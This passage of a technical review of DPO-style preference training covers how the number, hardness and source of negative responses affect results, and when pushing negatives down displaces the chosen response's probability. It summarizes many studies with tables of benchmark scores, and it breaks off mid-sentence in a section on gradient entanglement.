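On the 7B model, Leng and colleagues also varied the group size while keeping β fixed for each loss. With one chosen response and one negative, all four losses are the same as DPO, so the first row below comes from the DPO runs with the matching β.

| Responses per prompt | Averaged scores, β = 15 | MPO, β = 5 | Averaged pairs, β = 2 | Softmax, β = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
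| 2 | 43.3 | 46.5 | 48.5 | 48.5 |
| 4 | 45.4 | 49.4 | 50.6 | 50.9 |
| 8 | 49.8 | 50.9 | 51.7 | 51.8 |
| 16 | 51.2 | 51.7 | 52.0 | 50.9 |

The first two doublings of the number of responses improved scores with every loss. Going from 8 to 16 responses added at most 1.4 points, and scores with the softmax loss fell. Leng and colleagues suggest that further comparisons add less and less information and more noise.

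The gain from using four responses instead of two depends on how they formed the smaller groups. If they kept only the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses, the natural starting point at β = 2 is best-against-worst DPO, which scores 50.5, and going from two to four responses adds almost nothing. If they kept a random subset, the gain is still about 2 points.

BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, also distorts the averages. DPO's score on it fell from 71.5% at β = 2 to 51.5% at β = 5, which looks more like a problem with answer format than a loss of ability. That drop lowers the 15-test average by 1.3 points. The loss function on averaged scores had the same problem in the smaller groups, which accounts for about a third of the rise in its average from 45.4 to 49.8.

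In this experiment, the number of chosen responses grows with the number of negatives, from one to eight. Each additional chosen response contributes to both the preference loss and the likelihood term, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of K. A run with one chosen response and eight negatives would isolate it, but Leng and colleagues don't report one.

#### Groups without the likelihood term

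For the 7B model with β = 2, removing the likelihood term changed the result completely.

| Loss | With the term | Without it, best checkpoint | Without it, end of training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO, one random pair | 48.5 | 45.8 | 45.6 |
| Averaged pairs | 52.0 | 45.7 | 11.3 |
| Softmax | 50.9 | 46.1 | 8.8 |
| MPO | 51.2 | 42.7 | 4.5 |
| Averaged scores | 49.8 | 42.2 | 2.1 |

Without the likelihood term, every group loss ruined the model by the end of training, while DPO with a single pair lost only about 3 points. Even the best group-loss checkpoints, from about a quarter of the way through training, were hardly better than single-pair DPO. The pattern was milder on Gemma, where final scores were 8.6 to 17.5 for groups and 24.1 for single pairs. In these runs, larger groups helped only when combined with the likelihood term.

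Leng and colleagues got a less extreme result when they trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on its own fresh answers to mathematics problems, in groups of eight, sorted by whether they were correct. Without the likelihood term, the best checkpoints of the group losses averaged 44.1 to 46.6 on mathematics, compared with 43.5 for DPO. With the term, the group losses averaged 46.6 to 47.6 and DPO averaged 45.7. Groups therefore add about 1 to 2 points when the term is present, less than they add in mathematics on the OLMo models.

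### More negatives or a better selection?

When a developer samples more responses and keeps the best as the chosen response, the chosen response improves. If the reward scores follow a normal distribution, the best of two responses is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, the best of four 1.03, and the best of ten 1.54. An experiment that moves from two responses to ten therefore changes both the number of negatives and the quality of the chosen response that the model is trained towards.

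This affects the experiments in *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2025). Their method, LarPO, borrows ideas from search engines and trains in rounds, and the current model generates new responses in each round. In one test, DPO used two responses per prompt, while three other losses used four. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after three rounds.

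| Loss | Responses per prompt | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 2 | 41.4% | 36.4% |
| Softmax | 4 | 43.4% | 38.4% |
| LambdaRank | 4 | 43.8% | 40.3% |
| ListMLE | 4 | 49.8% | 38.0% |

With three negatives, the softmax loss scored 2.0 points higher than DPO on both models. LambdaRank and ListMLE, which are designed to learn from a ranking rather than just its winner, did better than the softmax loss in three of four cases. This is roughly what ranking theory would predict, although ListMLE had a large lead on Gemma but not on Mistral.

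In another comparison, LarPO's softmax version also used three negatives, but selected them and the chosen response from ten candidates. It scored 32.7% on Mistral-Instruct, compared with 20.4% for an iterative version of DPO with two candidates. This gain is about six times as large as the one in the table, though the loss has the same number of negatives. Jin and colleagues also tuned the sampling temperature, reused responses from earlier rounds and used a different reward model in this comparison, so the larger pool is only one possible explanation.

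They also varied the number of candidates directly, training Mistral on 4, 6, 8 or 10, with the best as the chosen response and the rest as negatives. Results improved with each increase, but by less each time.

In a further experiment, Jin and colleagues kept a single negative and changed only the pool. They trained Gemma on the best and the worst response, taken either from the current round or from all rounds so far. The larger pool raised the length-controlled win rate, as judged by a Llama 3 model, from 55.1% to 56.0%. With the same judge, the softmax loss on four fresh responses reached 60.4%. This suggests that a larger pool doesn't fully explain the softmax loss's lead, but the evidence isn't conclusive because reused responses come from weaker versions of the model.

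#### Sampling temperature

Temperature controls how randomly a model samples its responses. At a low temperature, the model stays close to its most probable answers, so the negatives tend to resemble the chosen response. Jin and colleagues found that lowering the temperature produced better models, down to about 1.0 for Mistral and 0.9 for Gemma. Below those values, the responses became too similar to form useful pairs.

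One experiment on GSM8K arithmetic problems compared four kinds of negative with DPO, always using one negative per pair. From worst result to best, these were an answer to an unrelated question, an answer to a different arithmetic problem, a wrong answer sampled at temperature 1, and a wrong answer sampled at temperature 0.7. So the type of negative can change the result even when the number stays at one.

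#### Three negative images

*Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* makes a similar comparison for multimodal models. Its method, MISP-DPO, keeps the response the same and uses images as negatives. It trains the model to give a description more probability when given the right image than when given any of three wrong ones. The method favours wrong images that differ from the right image in several ways and from one another.

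With LLaVA-1.5 7B, ordinary DPO on text alone lowered the share of answers with invented details on MMHal-Bench from 51.0% to 37.5%. Adding three random negative images lowered it to 36.5%, and adding three selected images lowered it to 32.3%. Averaged over all the benchmarks, the improvement over the untrained model was 21% for text alone, 22% with random images and 30% with selected ones. Most of the benefit of adding images therefore came from how they were chosen rather than from their number.

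### Recommendation models

Recommendation differs from chat in ways that favour many negatives. Titles drawn at random are almost always valid negatives, and the test resembles the training task. In the test, the model has to pick the right title out of about 20, and the hit ratio is the share of cases in which it succeeds.

Chen, Tan and colleagues compared one negative with three, using β = 1 throughout.

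| Training | LastFM (music) | MovieLens (films) | Goodreads (books) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO, one negative | 0.634 | 0.495 | 0.638 |
| DPO, three separate pairs | 0.641 | 0.495 | 0.663 |
| S-DPO, three negatives | 0.648 | 0.526 | 0.666 |

S-DPO, which uses the softmax loss, was best on all three datasets. On MovieLens, it led by three users in a test set that apparently contains 95, since the language models' scores are all multiples of 1/95. On the other two datasets, its lead over using three separate pairs was less than a percentage point. On LastFM, its hit ratio kept improving as the number of negatives rose from 1 to 15.

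#### When more negatives made recommendations worse

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Post Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, extended the test on LastFM to 19 negatives and compared three losses. (MPPO is another loss for several negatives.)

| Loss | 1 negative | Best result | 15 negatives | 19 negatives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DMPO (averaged scores) | 0.622 | 0.633, with 3 | 0.585 | 0.594 |
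| MPPO | – | 0.692, with 5 | – | 0.665 |
| S-DPO (softmax) | 0.639 | 0.675, with 19 | – | 0.675 |

DMPO and S-DPO are mathematically identical when there is one negative, yet their scores in the first column differ by 1.7 points. This gap gives a rough idea of how much results vary between runs. DMPO's rise from 1 negative to 3 is smaller than this gap, so it may be chance. The fall of nearly 5 points from 3 to 15 negatives is less likely to be chance, although the LastFM test set has only about 120 users.

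Hu and colleagues call this fall "preference optimization collapse" and attribute it to the large number of easy negatives. After supervised fine-tuning, the model already gives most random titles a lower probability than the chosen title. DMPO pushes all negatives down equally, so most of the push goes to titles that don't need it. During DMPO training, the share of negatives at least as probable as the chosen title rose from 6.3% to 7.6%.

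Hard negatives make up about 7% of a random sample whether it contains one title or 15, but DMPO's loss responds less to them as the sample grows. Suppose 7% of negatives are tied with the chosen response and the rest trail by βΔ = 5. With one negative per prompt, the gradient weight is 0.5 for a hard negative and 0.007 for an easy one, so hard negatives receive 85% of the total gradient weight. In larger groups, the easy negatives dominate DMPO's average, and the hard negatives' share falls to about 26% with three negatives and 9% with 15. With the softmax loss, their share would still be about 87% with 15 negatives, which fits S-DPO's steady improvement.

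As a remedy, Hu and colleagues propose DynamicPO, which keeps only the hard negatives in each group. If any negatives are more probable than the chosen response, it trains on those. Otherwise it sorts the negatives into three clusters by probability and trains on the most probable cluster. On average it keeps 3.4 of the 15 negatives. It also adjusts β for each negative.

With DynamicPO, DMPO's hit ratio at 15 negatives rose from 0.585 to 0.666 on LastFM, from 0.535 to 0.673 on Goodreads and from 0.638 to 0.699 on Steam, a dataset of video games. Without the adjustment of β, the LastFM score was 0.659, so selecting negatives accounts for most of the gain. S-DPO improved by less than 0.01 on each dataset, which is expected because its loss already concentrates on hard negatives. A simpler rule that always keeps the three hardest of the 15 negatives scored 0.649 on LastFM. Three random negatives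 had given 0.633, so the larger pool helped once the method selected from it.

### Do the gains come from computation or β?

None of the tests that increased the number of negatives kept the computation constant. In the table, "responses processed" is the number of responses that pass through the model for each prompt.

| Test | Negatives per prompt | Responses processed | β |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
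| Liu and colleagues | 1 to 16 | 2 to 32 | 0.1 |
| Leng and colleagues, 7B model | 1 to 8 | 2 to 16 | fixed for each loss |
| Chen, Tan and colleagues | 1 to 15 | 2 to 16 | 1 |
| Hu and colleagues | 1 to 19 | 2 to 20 | 1 |

The first two tests apparently kept the number of updates and the number of prompts per update constant, so each update used more responses as the number of negatives grew. If so, training the model with the most negatives took 8 to 16 times as much computation as training the model with one. No one knows how much of the gain DPO would have achieved with the same computation if it had trained on a new random pair from each group in every pass over the data.

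With β fixed, more negatives in the softmax loss act like a larger target margin. Leng and colleagues' results suggest that this margin isn't the main source of the gain. The averaged-pair loss has no such margin, yet its score on the 7B model rose from 48.5 to 52.0, a slightly larger gain than the softmax loss achieved at any group size.

Their sweep over β on the same model also shows whether eight negatives call for a different β than one.

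| β | DPO, one negative | Averaged pairs, eight | Softmax, eight | Averaged scores, eight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 48.5 | 52.0 | 50.9 | 49.8 |
| 5 | 46.5 | 50.7 | 48.2 | 50.4 |
| 10 | 44.3 | 47.6 | 45.3 | 50.8 |
| 15 | 43.3 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 51.2 |

The softmax loss and DPO both did best at β = 2, the lowest value in the sweep. If developers had to raise β to offset the softmax loss's extra margin, its best β should be higher than DPO's. The sweep doesn't show such a difference, but it can't rule one out, because both optima may lie below 2. Only the loss on averaged scores did best at a large β. The measured benefit of groups also depends on β. At β = 15, the softmax loss with eight negatives leads single-pair DPO by only 0.5 points, while the loss on averaged scores leads it by 7.9.

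## How bad should a negative be?

Annotators and reward models rarely mislabel an obviously bad negative, but the model being trained may already avoid such responses. A nearly good negative can teach it a finer distinction, although the preferred and rejected responses are more likely to be swapped by mistake.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, if two responses differ in reward by h, a fraction σ(−h) of the labels is wrong. Averaged over many labels, the push on the pair's gap is σ(h) − σ(βΔ).

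| Difference in reward | Wrong labels | Net push at βΔ = 0 | Net push at βΔ = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 38% | 0.12 | −0.26 |
| 2 | 12% | 0.38 | 0 |
| 4 | 2% | 0.48 | 0.10 |

At any given score gap, a pair with an obviously bad negative gets a stronger push than a pair with a hard negative. The case for hard negatives therefore depends on what the model learns from a pair about other responses. Learning to tell a good answer from gibberish helps little with plausible mistakes, and the obvious pair has little gradient weight once the model has separated its two responses.

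### Where should negatives come from in theory?

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence*, derive an answer by treating preference training as ordinary maximum likelihood. They assume that the chosen responses are samples from the ideal model of the KL-penalised objective, and approximate that model by

p(y|x) = μ(y|x) · exp(βs(y)) / Z(x)

where μ is a distribution that is easy to sample from, such as the reference model. The loss is then −βs(y_w) + log Z(x). The gradient of log Z(x) is an average over every response that p could produce, which nobody can compute. Contrastive divergence, a technique from 2002, estimates it from K samples of μ plus the chosen response, with weights

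w_i = exp(βs_i) / Σ_j exp(βs_j)

The result is the softmax loss, which reduces to DPO when K = 1. In this view, a negative is a sample for estimating Z(x), so nobody needs to have judged it bad. Good responses can appear among the negatives without distorting the average, because they also appear among the chosen responses. With one chosen response per prompt, that balance can hold only across similar prompts.

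MC-PO draws one negative from a fixed list of candidates with probability proportional to exp(βs_i) under the current model. With β = 0.1 and scores of 0, −10 and −30, the probabilities are about 70%, 26% and 4%. Before training, every score is 0, so all candidates are equally likely. MC-PO therefore favours candidates whose scores training has not yet lowered, rather than candidates of a fixed quality.

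MC-PO counts hardness twice when it turns the theory into a method. The weights w_i already give hard negatives their full share of the gradient. MC-PO uses these weights to draw the negative, and the DPO loss then multiplies its gradient by σ(−βΔ), which is also larger for hard negatives. The sampling rule also does not protect against wrong labels, since it is most likely to draw a high-scoring response, even if that response is good and was mislabelled as a negative.

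#### A formula for the ideal negatives

Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, start from the model that the developer wants, π*, and ask which negatives would lead DPO to it. If the chosen responses come from the reference model, the answer is

π_l(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · (π_ref(y)/π*(y))^β

This also follows from the optimum derived earlier for chosen responses from one distribution and negatives from another, by solving for the negatives.

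For a small β, the ideal negatives under this formula are only slightly worse than the reference model's usual output. Suppose the target makes one response 148 times as probable as the reference model does, and another 1/148 as probable. With β = 0.1, the first should appear among the negatives 0.61 times as often as in the reference model's output, and the second 1.65 times as often, up to a common constant factor.

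Using the formula requires knowing π*, which training is supposed to find. The formula also changes if the chosen responses are better than the reference model's average output, because π_w then replaces the first π_ref. Won and colleagues confirmed the result on artificial distributions over a set of classes, where DPO converged to the target and came closer to it than SimPO and three other losses. This test verifies the mathematics but doesn't help a developer pick negatives for a real model.

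#### How sampling moves the optimum

In the theory of Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, both responses in a pair come from the same distribution μ before anyone compares them. IPO's optimum is then

s(y) = (1/τ) · (average win rate of y against responses from μ) + constant

IPO separates good responses much less when most of the samples are obviously bad. In an example with τ = 0.1, responses A, B and C have rewards of 1, 0 and −4. If 90% of the samples are C and the rest are split equally between A and B, the score gap between A and B is 0.33, because both beat C almost every time. If only 10% are C, the gap is 2.1.

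DPO's optimum in this example is the same for any μ that covers all three responses, because the verdicts follow the Bradley-Terry model. With β = 0.1, its gap between A and B is 10. But when 90% of the samples are C, only 0.5% of the pairs compare A with B, so a finite dataset may contain too few of them.

When verdicts don't follow that model, sampling can even change how responses are ranked. Suppose people prefer A to B 51% of the time, A to C 60% and B to C 90%. IPO ranks B first if nearly all samples are C, but ranks A above B if nearly all are B.

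Repeated training creates a feedback loop because each round's samples, and sometimes its reference model, come from the previous round's model. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* proves that the model can then oscillate if preferences form a cycle, or concentrate on one response if they form a consistent ranking. Its simulations on 5,042 small preference tables built from human ratings showed both effects but didn't train any language models. Mixing in samples from a fixed source and keeping the model close to a fixed reference model make the process more stable.

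### Taking the worst of many samples

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) varied the quality of negatives directly in *Finding the Sweet Spot*. They sampled up to 400 responses per UltraFeedback prompt from the starting model, scored them with a reward model, and ran DPO on the best and the worst. Beyond a certain point, more samples made the result worse. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 45.2% with 5 samples, 46.9% with 20, 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400.

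They then sampled 200 responses per prompt and picked responses at fixed distances from the prompt's mean reward, measured in standard deviations (SD). The seven positions give 21 possible pairs, and they trained each of four starting models separately on each pair. The table gives length-controlled win rates when the chosen response is the best of the 200.

| Negative | Llama-3-Base | Llama-3-Instruct | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct |
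| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worst of 200 | 16.8% | 43.1% | 15.9% | 33.5% |
| 2 SD below the mean | 19.1% | 48.1% | 19.6% | 34.2% |
| 1 SD below | 18.6% | 47.8% | 17.3% | 31.7% |
| At the mean | 17.8% | 47.7% | 17.3% | 28.9% |
| 1 SD above | 17.6% | 38.1% | 16.1% | 23.3% |
| 2 SD above | 10.6% | 25.9% | 8.0% | 19.8% |
| Before DPO | 7.5% | 23.8% | 6.9% | 17.6% |

A negative 2 SD below the mean is best in every column, as Xiao and colleagues recommend. But on Llama-3-Instruct, negatives anywhere from there up to the mean give nearly the same result, and the largest decline over that range, on Mistral-Instruct, is about 5 points. Negatives close to the chosen response are clearly poor on all four models.

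The result for the worst response is stranger. If rewards are normally distributed, the worst of 200 responses lies about 2.7 SD below the mean, and about five of the 200 lie more than 2 SD below it. So replacing roughly the fifth-worst response with the very worst lowers the score by 5 points on Llama-3-Instruct. The worst responses may differ in kind, for example because they are broken text or the reward model misjudged them. Xiao and colleagues also tried targets of 3 and 4 SD below the mean, with results similar to those for the worst response. With 200 samples, those targets usually select the worst response or one near it, so these results add little independent evidence.

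They attribute the decline to saturation, arguing that the difference between the best and worst reward grows with the number of samples, so log σ of that difference approaches zero and the learning signal fades. However, DPO's loss contains the model's score gap, not the reward model's scores. The argument would fail even with scores from the reward model they used. For one of their example prompts, the rewards had a standard deviation of 0.004, so the expected difference with 400 samples is about 0.03, and σ(0.03) is 0.507, which is not close to 1. Their training curves are better evidence for saturation, because the loss fell lowest on best-against-worst pairs, which suggests that the model separated those pairs most easily.

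β may also play a part. Mistral-Instruct, where the worst negative cost less than a point, trained with β = 0.1, and the other three models used 0.01. With the smaller value, the gradient weight falls to 0.27 only at a score gap of about 100 instead of 10, so training pushes an easy negative down much further. Nobody has varied β and the quality of the negative together on the same model, so this remains a guess.

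#### A rule for larger samples

For practical use, Xiao and colleagues use the worst of five random samples as the negative and take the chosen response from all n samples. Results improved on all four models as n grew from 5 to 200, except for a slight drop on Llama-3-Instruct between 100 and 200. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for 2 SD below the mean, but under a normal distribution it averages only 1.2 SD below. The substitute still works because the optimum is broad. With the exact 2 SD rule, Llama-3-Instruct reached 48.1% with 200 samples and 49.1% with 400. The negative's target position stays the same as n grows, so the gain presumably comes from improvement in the chosen responses.

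### Requiring a minimum rating gap

Ratings can be used to select which pairs enter the dataset, instead of to set each pair's margin. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) tests this in Direct Nash Optimization, which in practice is DPO in rounds. In each round, the model writes several answers per prompt (five in the main runs), and GPT-4o adds one and rates them all from 0 to 6. An answer rated at least 5 can be a chosen response, and its negatives are the answers rated lower than it by a required gap. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct after three rounds.

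| Required gap | Pairs | Average rating, chosen | Average rating, negative | Length-controlled win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 148,764 | 5.78 | 3.70 | 36.6% |
| 2 | 55,402 | 5.81 | 3.39 | 37.7% |
| 3 | 24,926 | 5.79 | 2.01 | 39.0% |
| 4 | 13,575 | 5.82 | 1.42 | 37.4% |
| 5 | 1,815 | 5.97 | 0.92 | 38.1% |

The untrained model scores 31.7%. Each row is a single run, and Tsai and colleagues put the standard error of a raw win rate at up to 1.9 points, so the table doesn't show which gap is best. A run in another version of their code, also with a required gap of 2, scored 43.9%. That differs from the score for the same gap in the table by more than any two scores in the sweep differ from each other.

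The strictest filter leaves 1,815 pairs, not counting those reused from earlier rounds. With 32 pairs per update and one pass over the data, that gives roughly 57 updates, while the loosest filter gives about 4,600. Each clear pair may improve the model far more than the others do, or most of the additional pairs may be redundant. Training on 1,815 random pairs from the loosest set would distinguish these explanations, but Tsai and colleagues don't report such a run.

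A large rating gap doesn't weaken a pair's first update, because each round resets the reference model, which returns every score gap to 0.

#### Small gaps with equal amounts of data

In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) controlled for the number of pairs by dividing UltraFeedback into three groups by rating gap and drawing 5,000 pairs from each. They then trained Llama-3-8B on each sample with DPO. With smaller gaps, win rates were lower and the training loss fell more slowly. So an equal number of small-gap pairs is worse for DPO. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the negative, because a large gap on a bounded scale requires a highly rated chosen response.

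Pang and colleagues argue against discarding the small-gap pairs, because the chosen response may be worth imitating even when the comparison is doubtful. Their method, MixDPO, first runs DPO on the clearer pairs, in order of decreasing gap, and then supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses of the 7,387 pairs with gaps below 0.5. On Llama-3-8B, this raised the length-controlled win rate from 9.4% for plain DPO to 14.4%, with GPT-4.1 as judge. The Arena-Hard score fell from 20.4% to 16.6%, so the improvement isn't general.

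The method is also sensitive to the threshold. Raising it from 0.5 to 1 lowered the win rate from 14.4% to 6.5%. Raising it to 1.5, which sends about half the data to supervised fine-tuning, lowered the win rate to 3.8%, almost the same as the starting model's 3.7%. The supervised stage comes last, so a long one may undo the effect of DPO.

### Negatives from smaller models

In programming tasks, a negative can be nearly right and still certainly wrong. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, first by supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4o's solutions and then with DPO on 24,248 other problems. They varied only the model that wrote the negatives, all of which failed at least one test. The chosen response to each problem was always the same GPT-4o solution, which passed all its tests.

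Cai and colleagues found that negatives from a smaller model beat negatives from the student itself in all 18 combinations, whether they sampled the student's negatives before or after its supervised fine-tuning. For the 14-billion-parameter student, accuracy was 3.1 points higher on programming and 1.9 points higher on mathematics with negatives from a 3-billion-parameter model than with negatives from the original 14-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on 5,000 new programming problems rose steadily from 59.7% to 63.3% as the share of negatives from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 0% to 100%. Generating negatives with the smaller models also took 2 to 108 times less computation.

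The negatives still have to resemble real answers. For the three larger students, replacing them with gibberish of the same length gave about the same result as further supervised training on the chosen responses. Real negatives paired with the wrong problems did better than gibberish at every size, by up to 1.3 points. Shuffling the code tokens within these mismatched negatives still left an advantage of up to 0.7 points. Part of the benefit therefore comes from general features of bad code rather than from mistakes on the particular problem.

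In another test, Cai and colleagues kept the source fixed and sampled eight negatives per problem. They selected negatives to which the reference model assigned either low or high probability, and kept only problems where the alternatives passed the same fraction of tests and had similar lengths. The low-probability negatives did better for every source. With a 1.5-billion-parameter source, accuracy was 63.1% with low-probability negatives and 61.9% with high-probability ones.

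This doesn't directly contradict MC-PO, because its weights depend on how much a response's probability has changed since training began, whereas Cai and colleagues selected by probability under the reference model. But it counts against the intuition that the student's own near misses must be the most useful negatives. Jin and colleagues' temperature experiments favoured negatives close to the chosen response, at least until the responses became too similar. Their chosen responses usually came from the model in training, though, so negatives close to the chosen response were probably also close to the model. That doesn't necessarily hold for Cai and colleagues' study, where the chosen responses came from GPT-4o.

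### Does the chosen response matter more?

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) found in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that improving the chosen responses consistently improved the trained model, while changing the quality of the negatives made little difference. Improving both while keeping the quality gap between them constant also helped.

Their theory is less decisive than these experiments. It rests on the optimum π_ref · (π_w/π_l)^(1/β), in which the distribution of chosen responses, π_w, and the distribution of negatives, π_l, have equal and opposite effects. Pan and colleagues argue that two sets of negatives can still lead to similar models if they differ only in responses that are rare among the chosen ones. This holds as long as both sets cover the same mistakes. If the negatives are gibberish, π_l is about equally small for all sensible responses, so the formula only favours what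 is common among the chosen responses. Cai and colleagues' runs with gibberish negatives fit this prediction.

Pan and colleagues also show that DPO with fixed chosen responses and fresh negatives from the current model amounts to supervised fine-tuning. For the first step, the reason is simple. All pairs have a weight of 0.5, so the average update is proportional to

E[∇log π(y_w|x)] − E[∇log π(y_l|x)]

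When the negatives are unfiltered samples from the model itself, the second average is exactly zero, because the model's probabilities always add up to one. These negatives therefore contribute only noise at first. Keeping only the bad answers makes the average nonzero, which gives the negatives a direction.

In Xiao and colleagues' grid for Llama-3-Instruct, moving the chosen response from 1 SD below the mean to 2 SD above raised the win rate from 29.6% to 48.2% when the negative was fixed at 2 SD below the mean. With the best response as the chosen one, moving the negative from 2 SD below the mean up to the mean changed the win rate by only 0.4 points. The two findings agree over this range but diverge at the extremes, where using the worst response as the negative lowers the win rate by 5 points and using one 2 SD above the mean lowers it by 22.

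Tsai and colleagues' sweep fits too, since the chosen responses' average rating hardly moved while the negatives' fell by almost 3 points. The clearest exception is the study of smaller models, where changing the source of the negatives moved accuracy by more than 3 points with the chosen responses held fixed. So the quality of the chosen response usually matters more, but "limited impact" understates the negative's role when the alternatives differ in more than quality.

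### Separating hardness from volume, noise and source

Each of these comparisons changed something other than the hardness of the negative.

| Comparison | Number of pairs | Chosen responses | Who judged the pair | Source of negatives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Xiao and colleagues, one column of the table | same | same | reward model | same |
| Tsai and colleagues, required gap | 82-fold range | similar ratings | GPT-4o | mix varies |
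| Pang and colleagues, three groups | same | differ | language models | same dataset |
| Cai and colleagues, by source | same | same | unit tests | differs |
| Cai and colleagues, by probability | same | same | unit tests | same |

The last row is the cleanest test, but it varies how probable a wrong program is rather than how wrong it is. The first row varies quality with the least interference, but its labels are noisy because a reward model makes more mistakes on close pairs. The poor results for negatives above the mean could therefore reflect wrong labels or too little contrast. In Cai and colleagues' experiments, all the negatives had failed tests and the student's own negatives still did worse, so wrong labels can't be the only reason that hard negatives do poorly.

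Tsai and colleagues tried always treating GPT-4o's answer as the chosen response, even where GPT-4o had rated the student's answer higher. The length-controlled win rate fell from 43.9% to 35.2%. Using only pairs in which GPT-4o's answer had the higher rating gave 38.0%, so including the doubtful and reversed pairs lowered the rate by about 3 points. This estimate depends on the correction for length, because the raw win rate was higher with those pairs (42.0%) than without them (38.6%).

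Off-policy negatives don't seem to hurt training in themselves, since negatives from other models gave better results in every comparison in Cai and colleagues' programming experiments. However, the student models in those experiments had first learned to imitate GPT-4o, which also wrote the chosen responses. The results may differ for a model that writes its own chosen responses.

*RMO* (Ru, Huang and Zhang, 2026) proposes a way to tell a hard pair from a mislabelled one in data without unit tests. It trains a trial model on the whole dataset and discards a pair if its log-probability gap was negative at the start and became more negative. The idea is that learning from the other pairs should raise the gap for a hard but correct pair and lower it for a mislabelled one. The filter requires an extra training run, and because the gap isn't normalised for length, pairs with a longer chosen response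 are more likely to become candidates for removal.

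## When does pushing negatives down do harm?

Pushing a negative down does harm when the same update also lowers the probability of good responses, or when the probability it frees goes to something worse. Either can happen while the loss falls, because DPO and related losses depend only on the gap between two responses. The risk is greatest when the chosen response and the negative are similar. It also depends on how strongly the loss pushes the negative down compared with how strongly it pushes the chosen response up.

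### How the gap can grow while the chosen response loses probability

A language model computes all its probabilities from shared parameters, so changing the score of one response also changes the scores of others. As a result, a DPO step can make the chosen response less probable, which would not happen if training could move each response's score separately.

Suppose a model answers with a single word. It turns the prompt into a vector, the hidden embedding, and each word in its vocabulary has another vector, the unembedding. The inner product of the two is the word's logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Suppose also that the unembeddings lie on a line, with "Yes" at +1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2, and that training moves only the hidden embedding. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" then moves the hidden embedding in the direction −1 − (−2) = +1, which is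 also the direction of "Yes".

| Shift of the embedding | "No" (chosen) | "Never" (negative) | "Yes" | Log-probability gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 80% | 10% | 10% | 2.1 |
| 1 | 51% | 2% | 47% | 3.1 |
| 2 | 13% | 0.2% | 87% | 4.1 |

The gap widens and the DPO loss falls at every step, yet the model ends up answering "Yes".

### Likelihood displacement

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call a fall in the chosen response's probability during such training "likelihood displacement". They produced the "No" and "Never" case in real models by running DPO on one prompt at a time, with one-token answers. In OLMo-1B, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, averaged over ten prompts, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. In Gemma-2B, it fell from 0.65 to 0.44. IPO gave similar results, so a finite target for the gap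 doesn't prevent displacement.

Displacement can also be harmless. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the words that became notably more probable were variants of "Yes", such as lower-case "yes".

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a score that predicts which pairs cause the problem. Let H_w be the sum of the hidden embeddings at every position of the chosen response, and H_l the same sum for the negative. The centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) is

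CHES = ⟨H_w, H_l⟩ − ‖H_w‖²

where ⟨ , ⟩ is the inner product. The derivation treats the hidden embeddings as freely trainable and replaces a set of coefficients, which are mostly positive in practice, with 1. To test the score, they ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by it and trained models on sets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The higher the score of the set, the more the chosen responses lost probability, and the lowest-scoring sets raised it. Edit distance, an earlier candidate that counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict the fall.

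The score depends partly on the lengths of the responses. In Llama-3-8B, over 99% of the inner products between hidden embeddings are positive, so the sums grow with the number of tokens. If every inner product had the same value a, a 100-token chosen response with a 150-token negative would score 15,000a − 10,000a = +5,000a. Swapping the lengths would give −7,500a.

#### Training a model to refuse made it refuse less

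Razin and colleagues also tested a case where displacement is dangerous. They took unsafe requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark, sampled two responses to each from the model itself, and ranked refusals above compliant answers. The two models already refused most of these requests, so both responses were refusals in over 70% of the pairs. In those pairs, a small reward model picked the better refusal.

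| Model | Refusal rate before DPO | After DPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

These rates are for the training prompts, and the drops were similar on held-out prompts. The training aimed only at refusal, so a deliberate trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the result.

Training only on pairs where both responses were refusals was enough to cause the drop. Pairs where both responses complied also caused it, but in those pairs the model is trained towards a compliant response, so displacement isn't the only possible cause.

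Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES prevented the drop. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but keeping more brought the drop back. Pairs of one refusal and one compliant answer tend to have the lowest scores, so a developer could probably get much of the benefit by keeping only those pairs, without calculating CHES.

DPO has improved many models despite displacement, and Razin and colleagues infer that it is often benign in general instruction following.

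### Gradient entanglement

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, describe the same problem through gradients. Write g_w and g_l for the gradients of the two log-probabilities with respect to the model's parameters. A small step of plain gradient descent on the DPO loss changes the log-probabilities by about

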